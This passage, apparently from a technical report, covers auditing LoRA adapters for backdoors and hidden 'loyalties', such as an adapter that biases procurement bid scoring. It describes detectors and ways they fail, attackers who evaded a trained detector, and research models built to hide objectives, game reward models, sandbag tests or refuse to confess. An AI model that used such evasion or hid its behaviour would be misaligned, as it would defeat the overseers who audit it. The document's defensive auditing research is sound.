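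The AUC was often much better than the accuracy. A network trained on adapters with fixed-sentence triggers classified only 64% of adapters correctly when the trigger was biblical style, but its AUC was 0.965. It gave nearly all the backdoored adapters higher scores than the benign ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. An inspector with examples of the new backdoor could move the threshold, but could also train the network on those examples.

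Training on several kinds of trigger helped a great deal. Networks trained on three kinds, using a method designed to bring out what they have in common, reached 90% to 95% on the fourth. This is the best evidence so far that a detector can recognise a kind of backdoor it was not trained on. Sentence structure and biblical style are also less rigid triggers than a fixed phrase, since many different texts can have them. In all these cases, though, the backdoor's response was a single fixed label.

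The network also failed on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. Sun and colleagues trained the network on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA ones. Its AUC was 0.000, meaning that it rated every benign adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model whose matrices have different dimensions requires a new network.

### Testing an adapter with prompts

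Lelle's second detector runs the adapted model on known injections, with each of 21 short phrases placed in front of them, and records how often the adapter lets the injections through. It then calculates the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For one clean adapter, the highest rate was 2% and the average was close to zero. For an adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the highest was 100% and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points.

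If the phrases included citations of other internet standards, the gap and the average each separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, even when Lelle left out the exact trigger. Without those citations, the gap detected 25 of the 30 (83%) and the average detected 26 (87%), with no false alarms. The missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples. At those counts the backdoor itself was unreliable, with average success rates between 31% and 56%.

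The lack of false alarms on the four clean adapters is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. By the same formula as before, the rate could be as high as 53%. Lelle had also set the thresholds just high enough to clear those four adapters, so they couldn't have caused a false alarm. Lelle ran a fairer test by applying the same thresholds to other base models, with probes that resembled the trigger. This flagged all six backdoored adapters for the larger Qwen model and all three for Llama, and cleared the one clean adapter for each model. Probing therefore seems more portable than the weight statistics, though two clean adapters are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

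Probing worked partly because the models had learned broader triggers than the one in the training data. The small Qwen model responded to almost any citation of an internet standard, but much less to similar citations of other technical rules. Llama, trained on the same examples, had mostly learned to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger phrase. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time in the two adapters where it worked well. A broad trigger is easier to hit by accident, but an inspector can't predict which feature a model will learn to respond to.

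An inspector also can't count on a backdoor responding to a wide range of phrases. With a second trigger phrase, the small Qwen model responded to close variants and almost nothing else. When no probe resembled that phrase, the gap did not distinguish three backdoored adapters from a clean one. The average clearly flagged two of them, and the third was right at the threshold.

### The cost of random probing

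An inspector who has no idea what to look for could simply send a large number of varied prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 meets the activation condition. The chance that none of n random prompts meets it is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

The inspector needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance that at least one meets the condition. A company with 500 adapters would need 15 million, since each adapter may have a different condition. The loyalty might also fail to appear when the condition holds. If it appears 70% of the time, the rate Lamerton and Roger measured, the inspector would need about 43,000 prompts per adapter.

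The inspector must then recognise the one loyal answer among tens of thousands. That is easy if the model writes "HACKED", but a bid scored three points too high looks like any other bid. Even if the inspector noticed it, one unfair score would not prove a hidden loyalty, because honest models also make mistakes. The inspector would need enough loyal answers to see a pattern.

The agency needs far fewer tests if it uses realistic bids. If the condition holds for one bid in 20, 59 bids give a 95% chance of including at least one that meets it, and testing even a few hundred would be practical. Realistic bids are a better choice than a long list of odd phrases because a loyalty that helps a contractor win has to take effect on documents like those the contractor submits. The test fails if the condition depends on something the test bids lack, such as a reference number that the supplier and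 the contractor agree on later.

### From fixed triggers to loyalties

In these studies, neither weight-only detector was tested on a secret loyalty, and neither were Lelle's probing or the network that Sun and colleagues trained. Lelle explicitly excludes triggers that work only in certain contexts. The closest evidence comes from *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026), which uses no triggers. Paul tested whether an adapter's weights reveal what its maker was training it to do, and a loyalty detector would have to determine much the same thing.

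Paul made 38 adapters for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten were trained on good answers to users' questions, eight to prefer harmful answers to harmless ones, and six to prefer unhelpful answers to helpful ones. Most of the rest were made without training, by a method that writes a change of behaviour directly into the adapter. A logistic regression separated every pair of groups with an AUC of 1.00, using statistics much like those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, plus the directions of each adapter's strongest components.

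Adapters whose weights the detector scored as more suspicious also tended to comply with more harmful requests, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters. Adapters trained to give harmful answers complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the good ones.

But the experiment has a serious weakness. Paul trained the good adapters by showing the model good answers, and the bad ones by showing it pairs of answers and rewarding the worse one. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by recognising the training method, without learning anything about the adapters' aim. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem because both groups used the same method, but it had only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Each group also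 seems to have used a single set of 200 training examples and the same random seed, with the adapters differing mainly in the length of training, so the detector may have recognised the examples.

When Paul applied a detector for the trained adapters to the ones made without training, its AUC was 0.00, because it rated all of them less suspicious than every badly trained adapter. The adapters made without training produced only gibberish, so nobody would deploy one. But Sun and colleagues found the same reversal with AdaLoRA, and both results show that a low suspicion score means little for an adapter made in an unfamiliar way.

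Loyalties might be easier to find in the weights than backdoors. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty took far more training than their plain backdoor, and more training may leave a larger trace. But a benign adapter for a complicated task also needs a lot of training, so that trace could look like ordinary learning. A detector that looks for one simple, dominant link would also find less in a loyalty that responds to many different situations.

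The accuracy figures for fixed triggers probably don't carry over to loyalties. Switching from one fixed trigger to another often reduced a near-perfect detector to chance accuracy, and a loyalty differs more from either trigger than the triggers differ from each other. The general method may still work with a detector trained on loyal adapters. The ten that xero91 published, each with a matched control, would make a good first test, but ten controls are too few to set a threshold, because even zero false alarms among them would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

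The agency could commission a better set from a contractor, who could use the base model and a collection of the agency's forms to train 100 fair adapters and 100 that favour an invented bidder, with several training methods and activation conditions. The agency should keep one condition out of the detector's training set to test how well it detects a new kind of loyalty. The fair and loyal adapters would also have to match in everything except the loyalty, or the detector might learn to recognise an irrelevant difference, as Paul's may have done.

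The value of a clean result depends on what share of hidden loyalties the detector catches. Suppose the agency initially thinks there is a 5% chance that "tender-forms" has a hidden loyalty, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of adapters that have none. The table shows the probability the agency should assign to a hidden loyalty after the adapter passes.

| Share of loyal adapters that the detector catches | Chance that the adapter is loyal after it passes |
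|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

If the detector caught 95% of adapters with hidden loyalties, a pass would be strong evidence that an adapter has none. If it caught only 5%, it would flag adapters with and without hidden loyalties equally often, so a pass would provide no evidence either way. Nobody has measured the detection rate for hidden loyalties.

### A supplier that knows the detector

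All these rates come from adapters whose makers were not trying to evade detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to their detector, and they call defending against one who does an open problem. Sun and colleagues tested attackers who had trained a copy of their detection network, and many backdoored adapters then passed. They stress that evading detection considerably degraded the adapter. In their milder tests, however, the effect was mainly that the backdoor worked less often. The adapter kept its ordinary accuracy, so a buyer who checked only its usefulness wouldn't have noticed anything.

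The published accuracy of a public detector is therefore closer to a best case for the agency than to an expected result. The supplier has more time, knows the adapter better and probably has more technical skill. The agency can reduce this advantage somewhat by keeping its calibration adapters, threshold and test bids private, and by requiring the supplier to submit the final file before it reveals anything about the tests. It can also use methods that depend on different evidence. On the small Qwen model, Lelle's weight statistic detected all six backdoored adapters that at least one probing measure had missed, but on the larger Qwen model it was too unreliable to add anything.

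If the detector flags the adapter, the agency might want to repair it rather than lose a useful product. Sun and colleagues tried three repairs on an adapter that classifies film reviews and whose backdoor worked every time.

| Repair | Backdoor success afterwards | Ordinary accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| More training on clean examples | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0% | 64.6% |
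| Mixing in the original model's weights, then training on clean examples | 7.2% | 96.1% |

The last method nearly removed the backdoor with almost no downside. But the researchers could confirm this only because they knew the trigger and could try it again. If the agency doesn't know what activates the loyalty, it can't check whether a repair removed the loyalty or only made it activate less often. If the supplier can't explain a flag, it is safer to refuse the file and have someone else train a new adapter on examples the agency has read.

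## Comparing the model with and without its adapter

If the agency has both the base model and the "tender-forms" file, it knows exactly what the supplier added. It can run the same bid through the model with the adapter on and then off, and any difference must come from the adapter. Auditors often can't make this comparison, because many models arrive as a single set of weights and the maker keeps the earlier version.

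### Turning the adapter up and down

The auditor can also change the adapter's strength. If c is a number that the auditor picks, each matrix becomes

W = W₀ + c(α/r)BA

At c = 0 the agency has the base model, at c = 1 it has the supplier's product, and at c = 2 every correction is doubled. The auditor can also set c to 1 in some layers and 0 in the others to find out which layers a behaviour depends on.

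A precise test gives both versions the same text up to the deciding word and compares their probabilities for that word. Comparing finished answers is less precise, because one different word early on can change everything after it. In the earlier example of two close bids, the adapter raised the second contractor's probability from 47.5% to 52.5%. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose from −0.1 to 0.1, an increase of 0.2. If the adapter's effect grew in proportion to c, the log-odds would be −0.1 + 0.2c.

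| Strength c | Probability of naming the contractor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 87% |

A bias that looks like noise at the adapter's normal strength (c = 1) is obvious at five times that strength (c = 5). But a real model's behavior changes only roughly linearly with c, because later layers react to the changes in earlier ones, and a large enough c produces nonsense. The staff also never use the model at c = 5. Turning the adapter up is a good way to find suspicious behavior, but the auditor still has to confirm it at c = 1.

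### Reading the difference as words

These comparisons need a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Activation differencing can give the auditor an idea of what an adapter is about without one. A model's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers pass along as it processes a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of models before and after fine-tuning in five steps:

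1. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both models.
2. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's: δ = h_tuned − h_base.
3. They averaged δ over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions.
4. They converted the averages into words.
5. They added a multiple of an average back into the fine-tuned model while it answered unrelated questions.

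Averaging the differences removes whatever depends on the passage. If one passage gives a difference of (2, 1) and another gives (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which keeps only what the fine-tuning adds to both.

Two methods convert an average into words. The logit lens passes it to the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token. Patchscope uses a prompt in which several words each appear twice, and puts the average where the next word to repeat would be. The model then tends to write a word that fits the average. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of model.

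Adding the difference back, which researchers call steering, makes the model write text like its training data. When the researchers steered the cat model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee". When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and made the same request, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether an investigator, OpenAI's GPT-5, could use this information to describe what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. A second model graded each description from 1 to 5.

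| What the investigator had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator did better with just the differences than with 50 questions and no differences. But a general answer was enough for a grade of 2. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the investigator only had to say that the training was about baking. The equivalent for the agency would be finding that "tender-forms" is about tenders. The name of a favoured contractor is more like the specific details that earned a 4, a grade the investigator reached for fewer than a third of the models.

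The method doesn't need the exact base model. In a smaller test with five sets of false facts, the researchers subtracted the activations of an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet had chat training, and the investigator did about as well.

### Why the test models may be too easy

Minder and colleagues warn that models like theirs are probably unrealistically easy to read. They suspect overfitting: all the training documents for a model shared one subject, so the model learned to activate that subject whatever it was reading. To test this, they removed the difference and measured how well the model then predicted text. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the average difference, the repaired activation is

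h_repaired = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

where I leaves a list unchanged. With a difference that points along the first of two numbers, a base activation of (1, 4) and a tuned one of (3, 5), the repaired activation is (1, 5). The first number returns to its old value and the second keeps whatever the model learned. After this repair, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. That is what overfitting would produce.

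The traces also faded when the training data were more varied. Adding even 4,000 passages of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. The models sometimes learned the false facts less well too, but this did not explain the whole effect. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

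"Tender-forms" is presumably a narrow adapter, so activation differencing would probably produce words about tenders. If only a small share of the training examples taught a loyalty, as in Lamerton and Roger's diluted training sets, the loyalty would have to be detectable alongside the much stronger signal from tenders.

### Training one adapter to describe another

A more ambitious approach is to have the adapted model explain in words what its adapter does. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines this task for fine-tuned models in general. The fine-tuned model has weights θ₀ + τ, where θ₀ is the original weights and τ is the change, and an extra adapter must make the model answer questions about what τ does. For a LoRA adapter, τ is the set of updates (α/r)BA, one for each adapted matrix.

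Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built such an extra adapter, here called an interpreter. They first made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made the model favor a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a certain code. They then attached the interpreter alongside one topic adapter at a time, asked the model "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the interpreter until the right answer became likely. They trained the interpreter on 4,660 of the topic adapters and kept 100 for testing.

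On those 100, the interpreter for a Qwen3 model with four billion weights scored 4.76 out of 5. The model scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the interpreter, and guesses at the topic based on 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The interpreter worked without the code and did almost as well on adapters with a kind of trigger it was not trained on. It also worked on adapters of higher rank.

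One serious limit was that an interpreter trained for one task did not work on the other. Goel and colleagues trained a second interpreter to give the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22. When they swapped the interpreters, the topic interpreter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline interpreter scored 1.22 on topics, about as bad as having no interpreter. An interpreter for loyalties would presumably need loyal adapters to train on.

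Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to report the code instead of the topic, but these got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five base models. The codes had three digits, so this is no better than guessing. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour, because the model has to work backwards from its own trigger detector. The behaviour is more useful to the agency than the trigger, because questioning Lamerton and Roger's models never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already had the politician's name, and the topic interpreter provides roughly that.

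In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the poor transfer between tasks by using larger models and more varied behaviours. They built 682 adapted models, mostly from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. The models had known behaviours in eight categories, ranging from playing down fire risks to mentioning tidal pools in every conversation. They trained their main interpreter on six of these categories. In a second round of training, they trained it to favour its accurate reports over its inaccurate ones.

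The interpreter's size had the largest effect. In the Qwen3 family, the interpreter correctly described new behaviours of familiar kinds 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% at 14 billion. More varied training also helped, but less on unfamiliar models. On AuditBench, the 14-billion-weight interpreter's success rate rose from 1.9% with one category of training to 10.0% with five, and adding more categories did not raise it further.

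The interpreter's main weakness is false positives. When the researchers attached it to the plain base model, it often reported behaviours from its training set that the base model didn't have. An auditor therefore has to compare how often it reports a behaviour in the suspect model with how often it does so in models without it. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier built two models that deliberately underperform on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. The interpreter reported underperformance of some sort in 33.0% of its answers about these models and in 15.8% of its answers about models with other faults.

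By Bayes' rule, a single such answer would raise an initial suspicion of 5% to only about 10%. A hundred answers wouldn't be a hundred times as much evidence, because the interpreter may repeat the same mistake about the same model. The agency would do better to attach the interpreter to several fair adapters for the same forms and measure how often it wrongly reports a hidden loyalty.

### Auditing games

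*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) largely established the practice of testing auditors on models with known faults. One team trained a model to exploit the flaws of a reward model, the automatic scorer that guides training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective. Goel and colleagues point out that the investigators didn't have the original model, so they couldn't compare the two. The exercise is therefore a better guide to auditing a single set of weights than to auditing an adapter whose base model is available.

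People can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made it repeatable by using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and running it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. For each model, they trained one LoRA adapter to install the behaviour and a second to stop the model from confessing it, then added the two together.

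They tried 13 sets of tools in all. The table gives some of the success rates, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many situations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
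| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box and generated their own prompts in bulk. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have tried continuing raw text, it never did. Steering for honesty made the results worse, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted effort investigating them.

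The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they made the investigator slightly worse when the training against confession was stronger. Half of the example conversations were ordinary chat, so the weak results on these models may have the same cause as the fading traces that Minder and colleagues found with mixed training sets.

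White-box tools did help in some cases. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one run out of 16 with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features with recognisable meanings and had picked out features about AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

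AuditBench didn't test the main advantage that an adapter gives an auditor, which is the ability to compare the adapted model with its base. Its five white-box tools read or changed the activations of the adapted model alone, much as the investigators in the first auditing game had to. Its results therefore don't show that looking inside an adapted model adds little.

Shenoy and colleagues' interpreter depends on a known base model, and it got the best AuditBench result in these studies. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with it, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their own best tool. Still, the interpreter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, and it takes little compute to apply once trained.

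Shenoy and colleagues also tested the interpreter on a public replica of the model from the first auditing game, which had 52 separate habits that exploited the reward model. In 100 answers the interpreter revealed 16 of them, while the model alone revealed two. The interpreter's answers never stated the habits' shared aim. If an adapter had a broad loyalty, the agency might learn that it writes kind summaries of one contractor's bids and leaves out complaints about that contractor, but would have to work out for itself that both habits serve the same company.

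### Telling loyalty from knowledge

A contractor's name may appear among the words that an activation difference produces because the adapter favours that contractor, or only because the contractor wrote many of the bids in the training set. Activation differencing shows the subject of the training, but an auditor needs other evidence to learn how the model treats that subject.

The most direct evidence comes from swapping the name. The agency takes a set of bids and makes two copies of each, identical except that one carries the contractor's name and the other a rival's. It then scores both copies with the adapter on and off and computes

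D = (contractor − rival, adapter on) − (contractor − rival, adapter off)

| Case | Off: contractor | Off: rival | On: contractor | On: rival | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter knows the contractor but is fair | 75 | 75 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Adapter favours the contractor | 75 | 75 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Base model favours the contractor | 78 | 75 | 81 | 78 | 0 |

D misses the last case, although the scores with the adapter off reveal it.

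The number of bids this takes is manageable. If D varies from bid to bid with a standard deviation of σ points, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of d points with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/d²

bids. With σ = 4 and d = 1, that is 126. Checking ten bidders calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the number to a little over 200.

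The agency should choose several rivals that probably appeared in the adapter's training data about as often as the contractor, because a model may treat a well-known firm differently from an obscure one. A higher score for the contractor might be fair if the rules let past performance count and the adapter has learned that the contractor usually finishes on time. The agency can deal with this by putting the same delivery record into both copies.

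A name swap also fails to detect a loyalty if the activation condition is absent, because D is then zero however strong the loyalty is. Lamerton and Roger used Petri to compare the true principal with four other politicians on the 7-billion-weight model. Three of Petri's four scores separated the principal from the others when Petri was given both the principal's identity and the condition, but none did so meaningfully when it was given only the identity.

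Matched controls help distinguish a hidden loyalty from a side effect of ordinary training. For example, any training on procurement forms might make a model favour large firms, and the favoured contractor may be one. Comparing the adapter with a fair one, like xero91's controls, can rule out this explanation, although the agency would have to train its own control on data that only resemble the supplier's.

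The third kind of evidence comes from removing the difference and checking whether the favour disappears. Switching off the whole adapter shows that the adapter is responsible, but it also removes its ability to handle the forms. The repair used by Minder and colleagues is narrower and restores only a single direction to its old value. If the contractor's advantage vanishes and the model still handles the forms well, that direction probably carries the favour. If the name vanishes from the list of words but the advantage remains, the direction carried only knowledge, and the auditor has to look elsewhere for the source of the favour.

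Any such repair needs its own control. Minder and colleagues repeated their repair with 64 unrelated directions, and even those did noticeable damage on one of the three models. They measured only how well the model predicted text, so using the repair to test for favouritism would extend their method. None of these tests can show whether the bias was deliberate.

### Results on loyal models

There is little evidence from models with actual loyalties. None of the 33 models in Minder and colleagues' study had one. The closest was the model with a strong preference for cats. The investigator identified that preference from the activation differences, without asking the model any questions. Goel and colleagues' topic adapters are more like loyalties in one respect, since each has an activation condition, but a fondness for basketball doesn't advance anyone's interests. Lamerton and Roger ask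 other researchers to try white-box methods on their models, and cite earlier work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected backdoored models.

Activation differencing in its published form may miss a narrow loyalty because it averages over random text. This finds changes that are present all the time, and a narrow loyalty is supposed to be absent most of the time. Lamerton and Roger's adapters barely changed the model's output on ordinary chat. The agency could average over realistic bids instead, but the result would probably be full of words about procurement. It might help to compute the difference twice, once with the contractor's name in the bids and once with a rival's, and subtract one from the other. This should mostly cancel what the adapter learned about forms in general. None of these studies tested this suggestion.

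AuditBench includes one secret loyalty, the subtle preference for Russia's interests, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried all 13 sets of tools on it. But they developed the tools using six behaviours, including this one, so a good result on it would be weaker evidence than a good result on a loyalty they hadn't used in development.

A better test is the AuditBench behaviour in which a model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the investigator find it. Shenoy and colleagues made two interpreters to study this behaviour and one other, cheating on impossible programming tasks. The models never admitted either behaviour when asked directly. With an interpreter attached, they described the behaviours correctly in 22% and 26% of answers. This is encouraging because an auditor can ask hundreds of times, but the auditor would still have to tell the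 true reports from the invented ones.

In the same experiment, the researchers put each behaviour into the base model before they trained the interpreter, so the behaviour was no longer part of the difference. The interpreter then reported it in only 8% to 10% of answers. If the supplier merged "tender-forms" into the base weights and the agency trained an interpreter on the merged model, the agency could lose more than half the signal in the same way.

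## Establishing which adapter produced an answer

Even if the agency has tested "tender-forms" thoroughly and found it fair, the supplier could use a different adapter on the day the bids arrive. Better tests wouldn't help, because the agency would be testing a file that didn't produce the scores.

To rely on its tests, the agency needs to know which files it approved, which files the server loaded, and which of those the server applied to a particular request. For example, the agency may have approved only version 1, while the server loaded versions 1 and 2 and used version 2 to produce the disputed recommendation. The supplier can provide evidence from inside the server. The agency can also study the answers, which requires less cooperation but gives much weaker evidence of which adapter produced them.

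### Identifying the approved files

SHA-256, the usual way to calculate a file's digest, always produces 256 bits, and nobody has found two different files that give the same digest. The calculation takes a fraction of a second for a 35-megabyte adapter and a few minutes for a very large base model.

A single digest can cover everything that defines an approved combination. If H stands for the digest calculation, it is

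D = H(H(base model), H(adapter), strength, merging method)

If somebody raises the strength from 1 to 2, D changes but the digests of both files stay the same. The α in LoRA's scaling factor is normally in a small settings file next to the weights, so that file needs a digest too.

A digest depends only on a file's bytes, so two adapters that behave identically can have different digests. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the file's digest but leaves the product BA, and therefore the model's behaviour, the same. A mismatch needs an explanation but doesn't prove tampering. If the supplier has merged the adapter, the agency can check the served weights by repeating the merge from the approved files, with the same software and precision, and comparing the results.

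Red Hat advises operators to select adapters by digest rather than by a label such as "latest", which can later point to a different file. Its sample configuration describes a folder called "approved-v1.2.3" as pinned by digest, but a version number in a folder's name doesn't stop anyone from replacing the files inside.

A signature adds the identity of whoever vouches for the files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format and size, from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool first lists the path and digest of every file. The signer then signs the list, either with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person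 checking the signature specifies the expected identity and the service that confirms it.

Signing takes little more work than calculating the digests, but the agency must trust the signer to guard the key or account and must know what the signature is meant to certify. A supplier can sign a loyal adapter as easily as a fair one, so its signature would prove only that it released that file. The supplier couldn't later blame somebody else for the file, but a signature from the people who tested the combination would be more useful to the agency, especially if it covered D and not just the adapter.

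### Recording what the server did

Even after approving an adapter file, the agency needs two logs to establish which adapter the server used for an answer. A load log lists when each adapter entered and left memory, and a request log lists the adapter that each request used. Some servers keep very little of this information. Red Hat warns that if an operator has enabled runtime loading in vLLM, somebody can load an adapter, use it and remove it, leaving only routine success codes in the log.

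Logs are cheap, but the supplier writes them and could edit them later. A hash chain makes editing harder by including the digest of each entry in the next one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Suppose the supplier sends the agency the latest value of h every evening. If the supplier later changed an entry from March, every value of h from that entry on would change and no longer match the values the agency already has. But the chain can't expose an entry that was false when the supplier wrote it.

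For the disputed recommendation, a good record might look like this, with the digests shortened:

| Field | Example | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | 48,213; 14 May, 10:32 | Find the bid, and notice gaps in the numbering |
| Digest of the full input | 7c1e… | Check the documents and any instructions the supplier's application added |
| Digest of the base model | a90b… | Compare it with the audited model |
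| Digest of the adapter and its settings | 3f52… | Compare it with the tested adapter |
| Strength and merging method | 1; not merged | Check that the combination is an approved one |
| Server program and number format | e6d4…; 16-bit | Set up the same server again |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Temperature 1; seed 91207 | Repeat the model's random choices |
| Digest of the answer | 18aa… | Check that the filed recommendation is the one the server produced |
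| Digest of the previous record | c47d… | Detect deleted or altered records |
| Signature | Made with the server's key | Check which server issued the record |

The input field matters because a supplier could also bias the model with a hidden instruction, without changing the adapter. The field contains only a digest of the input, so the record doesn't expose the bidders' secrets, but the agency has to keep the original documents to check against it. Each record would take up less than a kilobyte.

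Records like this seem to be rare at best. Sharif states in a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version. Sharif is proposing a system to fill this gap, so the assessment isn't neutral.

### Attestation and mathematical proof

Hardware attestation is meant to prevent the supplier from using the server's key to sign a false record. The processor has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's owner can't read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware calculates digests of the software and signs them with a key built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

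Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this slows output on an NVIDIA H100 GPU running a Llama model with eight billion weights. A single request ran 15.4% slower. With 64 requests at once, output fell by only 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, so the slowdown would be minor on a busy commercial server.

Adapters leave a gap in this protection. An attestation made at startup covers the program and the files it has loaded by then. If the program can load adapters later, the attestation stays valid whichever one it loads. The program must therefore refuse any adapter that isn't on a fixed list, or calculate each adapter's digest itself and sign every record inside the protected area. Somebody has to read the program's source code to confirm this. The agency would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code's reviewers, but no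 longer the supplier's staff.

Apple uses a similar check for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for its phones. The phone sends data only to a server that attests to running software listed in a public log. For the agency, such a log would have to list adapters as well as programs.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly while keeping some of the inputs, such as the weights, secret. The agency would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. But producing the proof is very slow. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token recommendation would take about 15 days, and the single token that decides the winner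 would take about 44 minutes.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) applies such proofs to LoRA training. Its protocol, zkLoRA, lets a company prove that it followed the fine-tuning procedure correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The proof doesn't establish which adapter a server later used to produce an answer. It also wouldn't rule out a loyalty, because a company can correctly train an adapter on examples that favour one contractor.

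### Replaying a recorded answer

If the record includes the random seed, and the agency has copies of the base model and the approved adapter, it can use a much cheaper check. Many servers choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's raw score and taking the highest total:

total for candidate i = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the raw score, T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, and gᵢ is noise that the seed determines. Karvonen and colleagues give the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model, recreate the noise and check whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where a token differs, the gap between the two totals measures how serious the mismatch is. The method needed only 300 tokens to almost perfectly detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits.

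The method's main tests covered compressed weights, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs rather than adapters, but it suits the agency's problem well. In the earlier example, a loyal adapter raised a contractor's chance of winning a close decision from 47.5% to 52.5%. At temperature 1 and with the same noise, the loyal adapter and a fair one would pick different winners in 5% of such decisions. These are the decisions the loyalty changed, and each would appear in the replay as a mismatch at the winner's name.

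However, the gap between the totals in this example can't exceed 0.2, and small numerical errors also tend to reverse close decisions. One such mismatch would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove anything. The agency should also choose the seed itself, since a supplier could otherwise try several until one gave the result it wanted.

Some verification systems send a compressed copy of the model's internal activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this proves only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

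### Testing the service from outside

If the supplier provides no records, the agency can still send prompts and study the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines the problem in the form most later work uses. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

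Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It then computes
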